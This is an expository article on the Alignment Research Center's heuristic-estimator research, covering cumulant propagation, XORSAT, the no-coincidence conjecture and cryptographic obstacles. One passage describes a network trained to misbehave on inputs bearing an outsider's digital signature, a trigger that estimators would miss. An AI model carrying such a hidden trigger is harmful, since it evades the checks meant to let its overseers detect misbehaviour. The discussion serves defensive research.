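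Width can also weaken higher-order dependence. Fischer and colleagues give conditions under which the higher cumulants of a trained layer with N units shrink as 1/√N or faster. Individual weights must be no larger than about 1/√N, and correlations between pairs of units must be about 1/N. The next layer's weight vectors must also pick out nearly uncorrelated combinations of the current layer's activity. The weights can still change substantially during training. The conditions are stricter than necessary, since even wide random networks have correlations of about 1/√N, and two jointly Gaussian units have no higher cumulants even when perfectly correlated.

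Kuang and Lin's own counterexample has one unit per layer. The hidden unit outputs 2 if a Gaussian input is positive and 0 otherwise. The output unit switches on only if it receives more than 3, so it never does. The hidden value has mean 1 and variance 1, and a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would exceed 3 with probability 0.023. Multiplying the output by a large weight makes the error arbitrarily large. A trained unit that is either fully on or fully off could cause the same error if a later unit depends strongly on it. If the later unit sums many such values that are nearly independent, the sum is close to Gaussian.

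### Replica estimates with restricted training

The replica method from physics has also produced estimates for trained networks, but only by limiting what training can change. *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues, 2018) used it to calculate each layer's entropy, which measures how spread out the layer's activity is. For layer ℓ of a large network, the paper's formula replaces an infeasible sum with a search over 4ℓ numbers.

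The formula assumes that each weight matrix has the form USV, where U and V are random rotations, independent of those in other layers, and S is a diagonal matrix that stretches or shrinks each direction. Independent Gaussian weights have this form before training. To preserve it during training, Gabrié and colleagues kept U and V fixed and trained only S. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this leaves 1,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

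Networks with this restriction can still learn to recognise MNIST digits, but training can't align a layer's weights with the directions in which the previous layer varies most. Such alignment is one of the main ways training breaks independence assumptions, so the method avoids the difficulty instead of solving it. Gabrié and colleagues proved the formula for two layers with Gaussian weights. They checked it numerically in linear networks during training and assumed that it also holds in nonlinear ones.

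More recent work in this tradition mostly addresses a different question from ARC's. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) studies a multi-layer network that learns as well as possible from data produced by another network. The paper calculates E[ln Z], where Z is a sum over possible weights, and uses it to find how much information the data contain about the weights of the network that produced them. This describes typical learning outcomes, whereas ARC wants to know the average output of one network whose weights are already known.

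### Very small trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* collection contains trained networks small enough that one might hope to understand them completely. The best-studied are recurrent networks trained to take a sequence of random numbers and output the position of the second largest. ARC tried to estimate the accuracy of three of these networks from their weights.

| Parameters | Neurons | Sequence length | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate |
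|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 1 error in 13,000 | much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

The smallest network has to identify the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in different regions of the plane. Near the line x₀ = x₁, where mistakes are possible, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only in two thin wedges beside that line, each about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. Together they make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or about 1 in 13,000. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate this fraction as closely.

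This analysis checks every region in which the network is linear, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC reduced the work for the 32-parameter network by using approximate symmetries, but that was not enough for the 432-parameter network.

ARC found partial explanations of the trained network. One neuron stores approximately the largest number before the most recent one, and another stores how much the most recent number raised that maximum. Three more neurons combine these values, for instance to find the maximum with one earlier number left out. ARC used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which reached 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that ARC could not interpret, and the small errors in each description add up.

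Knowing what several neurons do is therefore not enough to estimate how often the whole network is right. ARC has set the 432-parameter network as a public challenge. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging a method's squared error over many noisy versions. Methods for wide networks help little, because the network has only 16 neurons and runs for ten steps. Its ratio of depth to width is about 0.6, which would be too large for cumulant propagation to be reliable even if the weights were random.

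### Structured weights with a random remainder

Wu and colleagues propose to fix this by dividing the weights into a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random part. The estimator would analyze the structured part in detail and treat the rest as it treats a random network. The idea comes from number theory, where mathematicians study the primes in a similar way. Wu and colleagues leave the details to future work.

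The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests that advice could describe the structured part by specifying which higher-order cumulants to track. A second algorithm would update this advice after every training step. The advice would be a list of ten units for the parity example and the coefficient tensors for the two-layer network. ARC has not published a general way to find such advice.

Another version also compresses the weights, by describing them as a random draw from a structured distribution. The Hopfield network is a simple case. With 1,000 neurons and 50 stored patterns, it has about 500,000 distinct weights, all determined by the 50,000 signs in the patterns. An estimator also needs these patterns to compute the correct reaction term.

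Training can also select weights for which there is no structural explanation. Suppose a training procedure draws 1,000 random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. Selection alone will typically put that average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for random networks. An algorithm that observed the training could record this in the advice, but the estimator would have to accept it without checking. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) allows this when the advice comes from observing the training. Requiring the estimator to check the advice would mean multiplying its allowed running time by about the number of weights, which ARC does not expect to be feasible in practice.

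Cumulant propagation starts from a mathematical description of the inputs, but for photographs or text there are usually only examples. Wu and colleagues call this another key challenge. One way around it is to put a generative model in front of the network, so that the combined system turns random numbers into, say, pictures of animals and then classifies them. The estimator has to analyse both networks, and its estimate applies to real pictures only to the extent that the generated ones resemble them.

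ARC itself has doubts about the compression version, apart from the problem of one-way functions. When ARC proposed the idea in 2025, it was unclear whether an algorithm could find the compressed description in about the time that training takes.

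## Structure that local reasoning cannot see

Large systems of random parity equations defeat a search guided by BP, although the elimination method from school algebra solves them quickly. Computer scientists call this problem k-XORSAT. Each equation involves k randomly chosen bits and requires their sum to be even or odd. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, a small system with k = 3 is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, x₁ + x₂ + x₄ = 0, x₁ + x₃ + x₄ = 0, x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 1.

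If two bits of an equation are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the equation gives no information about the third. Uniform messages therefore solve the BP equations, and BP gives every bit a probability of 1/2, so a search that relies on BP has to guess. Suppose it sets x₁ to 0. Uniform messages still solve the BP equations, so nothing indicates a mistake. If the search then sets x₂ to 0, the first two equations force x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0, which violates the third equation. Setting x₂ to 1 also fails.

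Adding all four equations gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 0, because every bit appears three times. Subtracting the first equation from this sum gives x₄ = 1, and subtracting the others gives x₃ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ = 1. Gaussian elimination applies this method systematically. It takes about N³ steps for N bits, so 1,000 bits take about a billion steps, whereas there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings to try.

### Clusters that do not make a problem hard

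In large random systems with k = 3, the guessing search fails once α, the number of equations per bit, exceeds 2/3. Halfway through the search, a free bit is in about 1.5α equations that have exactly one other free bit, so setting it forces about 1.5α further bits. When α exceeds 2/3, each forced bit forces more than one other on average, and the forced values spread until they contradict each other.

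Clusters appear later, at α = 0.818. If a bit appears in only one equation, we can always choose its value to satisfy that equation, whatever the other bits are, so we can remove both and repeat. About 3αe^(−3α) of the bits appear exactly once at the start, according to *Introduction to Phase Transitions in Random Optimization Problems* (2007). This peeling removes every equation when α is below 0.818, but above that it leaves a core in which every bit appears at least twice. Each solution of the core corresponds to one cluster (*The Space of Solutions of Coupled XORSAT Formulae*, 2013). For 1,000 bits and 850 equations, the standard formulas give a core of about 511 bits and 468 equations, which makes 2⁴³ clusters with 2¹⁰⁷ solutions each.

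*On the cavity method for decimated random constraint satisfaction problems* (2009) contrasts these XORSAT clusters, which are all the same size, with those of k-SAT, which vary widely in size. Because no small group of XORSAT clusters holds most of the solutions, the Bethe estimate of 2^(N−M) solutions for M equations stays correct until α = 0.918. Beyond that point the core has more equations than bits, so a typical system has no solution, but with 950 equations the estimate is still 2⁵⁰.

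*The set of solutions of random XORSAT formulae* (2011) reports the argument that clustering is closely related to the failure of standard algorithms. Gaussian elimination avoids the problem because it combines equations from across the system instead of improving a guess bit by bit. It is also not stable in the sense of the overlap gap property. In the four-bit system, for example, changing the right-hand side of one equation changes three of the four bits in the solution.

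A second small system shows the same thing for an estimate:

a + b + c = 1, a + d + e = 0, b + d + f = 0, c + e + f = 0.

Each of the four equations holds for half of the 64 settings, so presuming independence gives 64/16 = 4 solutions. The Bethe estimate is also 4. But every bit appears in exactly two equations, so adding all four gives 0 = 1, and there are no solutions. If the right-hand sides had added up to 0, there would have been 8 solutions. Any three of the four sums are independent, so the dependence appears only at the fourth order, as in the parity example from trained networks, but adding the equations reveals it without computing any cumulants.

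Failed independence reasoning therefore doesn't indicate that a problem is hard, but the argument that repairs it can be fragile. Suppose we flip a random 1% of the right-hand sides in a large system with many more equations than bits, then try to recover the original solution. Elimination fails because each step combines equations and their errors accumulate. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving this version, and some encryption schemes rely on its difficulty.

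### The no-coincidence principle

The Alignment Research Center's approach depends on there being an argument to find whenever an estimate is badly wrong. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes this idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, we would expect someone to be able to explain why.

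Ordinary coincidences do not need a reason. Hilton gives the example of 1,024 possibilities, each of which takes 10 bits to specify and has a 1% chance of occurring. About ten of them should occur by chance. The principle applies only to coincidences that occur much more often than chance predicts.

ARC's precise version concerns reversible circuits, whose gates never lose information. Such a circuit C turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the outputs were independent, P(C) would have a probability of

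(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10 this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The true probability for large n is much higher, because some circuits satisfy P for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program V that reads a circuit and advice of moderate length. Every circuit with property P must have some advice that V accepts, but 99% of random circuits must have none.

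The advice can fall short of a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Whether the output ends in n zeros then depends only on the 2n scrambled bits, and only 2ⁿ settings of these end in n zeros. The probability of P rises from e^(−2ⁿ) to about (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ), or 37%. Advice that points out the unchanged bits therefore makes P unsurprising, though whether a particular circuit satisfies P is still down to chance. V has to accept this advice even for the 63% of such circuits that do not satisfy P, because it cannot distinguish them from those that do.

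An earlier version of the conjecture used circuits with one output bit and the property that the output is always 1. ARC dropped it partly because V could run the circuit on some random inputs. In the current version, a random input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros only once in 2ⁿ tries, so sampling is of little use.

Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every efficient V either misses some circuit with property P or accepts more than 1% of random circuits. Neyman, a researcher at ARC, notes that a disproof would not have to exhibit any particular circuit. A disproof would still be very difficult. If the conjecture's 99% became 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly means that every claim that a search has no solution has a short proof. Since NP = coNP would make the 99% version true, an unconditional disproof would also show that NP ≠ coNP,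 and hence that P ≠ NP. A disproof that relies on a cryptographic assumption might be easier. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they aren't enough to rule out that some circuit satisfies P by pure chance.

There is little evidence so far on whether the conjecture is true. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those with property P had obvious structure that explained it. But small circuits leave little room for more complicated explanations. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an additional assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms. This implication would also make the weak form easier to refute. ARC writes that a disproof might cause it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and to change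 its research direction.

### Wide random networks as a baseline

Before calling a network's behaviour a coincidence, we need to know what a network without special structure would do. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) asked when a wide network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs. They treat the weights as random, whereas ARC's estimates average over inputs.

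Take two inputs and let c be the correlation, over random weights, between the values that they produce at the same neuron. In a very wide network, using the Hermite coefficients a_k from before, the next layer has the correlation

c′ = (a₀² + a₁²c + a₂²c²/2 + …)/E[φ(z)²].

If c is 0, c′ is a₀²/E[φ(z)²], where a₀ is the average of φ over a standard Gaussian. The outputs can therefore become independent only if a₀ is 0. Dunbar and Aaronson show that this condition is also sufficient if φ is nonlinear and no input is a multiple of another. The correlation then shrinks exponentially with depth.

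ReLU does not meet the condition, because its a₀ is 0.399, so different inputs produce more similar activity with each layer of a deep ReLU network. Subtracting 0.399 from every ReLU output makes the average 0, and each layer then multiplies a small correlation by about 0.73. The S-shaped function tanh also meets the condition. Assuming independent outputs by default is therefore reasonable for a wide random tanh network but not for an ordinary ReLU network.

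The result relies on an expansion that ignores some effects of finite width. The width generally has to grow exponentially with the depth to make the remaining dependence exponentially small in the depth. Random reversible circuits are a cleaner test case because the dependence between their outputs is already exponentially small at moderate size.

Dunbar and Aaronson also propose a no-coincidence conjecture for networks, but take no position on whether it is true. It concerns random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth of order log n. A network has property P if none of the 2ⁿ inputs with entries ±1 gives an output negative in every coordinate.

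This wording seems to need a repair. A random output is negative in all n coordinates with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we expect one such output among 2ⁿ inputs. If the outputs behave like independent ones, about 1/e, or 37%, of random networks have no such output by chance, and V could not accept all of those networks while rejecting 99% of random ones. Checking only half of the output coordinates would fix this, since the expected number would then be 2^(n/2) and the probability of none about e^(−2^(n/2)). Hilton has said that ARC would have to abandon its own version if P turned out not to be rare in random reversible circuits.

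### Reasons that nobody can recover from the finished network

If the conjecture holds, suitable advice exists, but cryptography provides examples where finding it is infeasible. Suppose a program computes two bits that behave like independent fair coins as the input varies, and outputs 1 if either bit is 1. With the original code, an estimator can presume the bits are independent and immediately get an average output of 3/4. Now suppose somebody obfuscates the program, scrambling the code beyond any efficient analysis. A few hundred sample runs would still put the average close to 3/4. But a mechanistic estimator can't assume that other inputs resemble those it has run, and the two bits are no longer visible in the code.

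This is a more serious challenge to ARC than the clusters of random k-SAT, because here sampling easily measures the answer. But the estimator could solve the problem if its advice contained the original program and the random numbers used to obfuscate it. It would repeat the obfuscation, check that the result matches the network exactly, and then analyse the original program. An obfuscated program is normally much longer than the original, so this advice should fit within ARC's limit on length.

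The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to get such advice by watching training and adding each new fact to the advice as the model learns it. According to ARC's 2026 overview, cryptography suggests that extracting all of these facts from the finished model would be infeasible, but extracting them during training seems likely to be possible.

Access to training may not be enough, first because a complete record of training does not by itself explain the network's behaviour. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program and a random seed would reproduce its weights exactly. An estimator could use that program to train the network again, but this would not give it the network's win rate. ARC tentatively suggests supplying a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before, but has not shown how an estimator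 would use them.

The record may also begin too late. If developers start from weights that someone else has already obfuscated, the original program does not appear in their training run. Even with a full record, each training step changes all the weights slightly, and nobody has shown that structure always forms in pieces that an algorithm can recognise as they form.

Another limit is that an estimate can be accurate for random inputs but useless for the inputs that matter. Suppose training makes a network misbehave whenever its input carries an outsider's valid digital signature. The network needs only the public rule for checking signatures, so the outsider's secret key never appears in the training record. An estimator that accounts for the rule would correctly give a random input almost no chance of passing, but the outsider can produce a valid signature at any time and trigger the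 misbehaviour.

Watching training therefore answers the cryptographic objection when the unobfuscated structure appears in the training record in a recognisable form. Whether ordinary training produces such a record is an open empirical question.

### Combining proof with statistics

A more basic objection is that a heuristic estimator is an attempt to merge proof and statistical argument, which only happen to be used side by side. Number theorists estimate the count of twin primes with a statistical model, then use logic to prove what they can. The estimates may work simply because simple models often fit. If so, their success is no reason to expect one formal language that covers both proofs and statistical arguments.

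This objection is weaker for circuits, because logical and statistical arguments can both explain the same fact about them. Suppose one output bit of a circuit is always 0. The last gate may ignore its inputs and return 0, which is a logical explanation. Or the bit may depend on only three inputs in a way that looks random, in which case it is 0 on all eight settings of those inputs with probability 1/256. Explaining why circuits have this property much more often than random functions do requires counting both kinds of circuit, as well as those that combine the two. This problem is well defined, and solving it takes both logic and statistics.

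The logical part can be arbitrarily deep. A circuit might search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of primes, and output 1 if it finds one. We now know that this circuit always outputs 0. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof in November 2026 and that several independent programs checked it. The proof is 17 million lines of code, while the search program could be short. A shorter proof may exist, but this example shows that the known reason for a circuit's behaviour can be far longer than the circuit. ARC allows advice only about as long as the network's weights.

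Two objections remain besides the cryptographic one. The first is that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any fixed system of axioms cannot prove some true statements of the same form as the Riemann hypothesis. ARC answers that advice only has to make a property plausible, so advice may exist even when a proof does not.

The choice of what to presume independent is harder to defend in general. In the six-bit system, one could treat all four equations as independent or only three of them, and the estimates differ. Whether a choice is accurate is a mathematical question about that particular system, so there may be no universal rule for making it. Together with hidden cryptographic reasons, this possibility favours studying particular kinds of network over seeking a general theory. ARC's results on random networks and random half-spaces are examples of such work.

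### Errors that an estimator should not be able to predict

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to find a general rule for choosing between estimates. Its *Research update* on heuristic estimators starts from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors. If it could, its estimate should already include the correction.

ARC's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before we calculate any roots, our best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. Each calculation changes the estimate, but nobody could have predicted the direction beforehand.

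In symbols, let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a part of Π. The principle suggests that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

so the estimator's guess about its own later estimate should equal its present one. But an estimator could satisfy this rule by recognising expressions of this form and returning the required answer, without being any good at other estimates.

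ARC therefore tried a version that measures real errors. Take many quantities Y from some distribution, and let X be anything that one can calculate about each of them. An estimator f is *accurate* with respect to X if

E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0.

If this average is not zero, adding a suitable multiple of X to the estimate reduces the mean squared error. In one of ARC's examples, Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the estimator returns 3c₂. Its error, 2c₁, has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with the estimate, so the estimator passes both of those tests. But the average of the error times c₁ is 2, and adding 2c₁ to the estimate makes it exact.

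The six-bit parity system works the same way. If the right-hand sides are random, the estimate of 4 solutions is correct on average, and the error is +4 or −4 with equal probability. Someone who looks at only three of the equations cannot tell which. Let X be +1 if the right-hand sides add up to 0 and −1 if they add up to 1. The average of the error times X is 4, and the corrected estimate, 4 + 4X, is always right.

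The principle separates failures that an argument can repair from failures that the estimator has no way to predict. Which kind a failure is depends on what the estimator can calculate. If a program is obfuscated, someone with the original code may be able to predict the error perfectly, even though it looks like noise to everyone else.

Number theory has an example with both kinds of question. Let λ(n) be +1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. ARC's default estimate is 0 for each λ(n) and for the average up to 2³⁰. According to *Higher uniformity of bounded multiplicative functions*, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the average up to N is at most about 1/√N in size, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of N. For N = 2³⁰, 1/√N is about 0.00003, so the default is very good for the average.

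ARC's overview goes further and states that independence between different values would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, but this claim is too strong. That λ(n) doesn't help to predict λ(n + 1) is part of Chowla's conjecture, which nobody has derived from the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the errors average almost to zero, and Chowla's conjecture adds that neighbouring values can't predict them.

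ARC eventually rejected accuracy as the definition it was looking for. One reason is that combining estimates can be infeasible even when each is easy to calculate. For jointly Gaussian variables with mean 0, the average of a product is a sum over all ways of pairing the variables:

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Cov(Z₁, Z₂)Cov(Z₃, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₃)Cov(Z₂, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₄)Cov(Z₂, Z₃).

With many variables there are too many pairings to list, but one can efficiently add up some large groups of them. ARC proved that finding the best weights for combining two such partial sums is as hard as 3-SAT. It did not rule out finding approximate weights efficiently, though the obvious sampling method can take exponentially many samples.

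The other reason is that judging estimates by accuracy can rule out a sensible one. For example, the permanent of the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Three versions of the presumption of independence estimate it from the row sums, the column sums and the total of all entries, respectively.

| Estimate of the permanent | Value |
|---|---|
| From row sums | 10.5 |
| From column sums | 12 |
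| From the total | 12.5 |
| Row estimate × column estimate ÷ total estimate | 10.08 |
| True value | 10 |

The combination in the fourth row is never negative for a matrix of positive entries, and here it is closer to the true value than any of the three estimates it combines. But it does not satisfy accuracy over any natural distribution of matrices. The weighted sum that satisfies accuracy for Gaussian entries can give a negative estimate for a matrix without negative entries. ARC knew of no natural way to get both properties and left open how to state the principle of unpredictable errors correctly.
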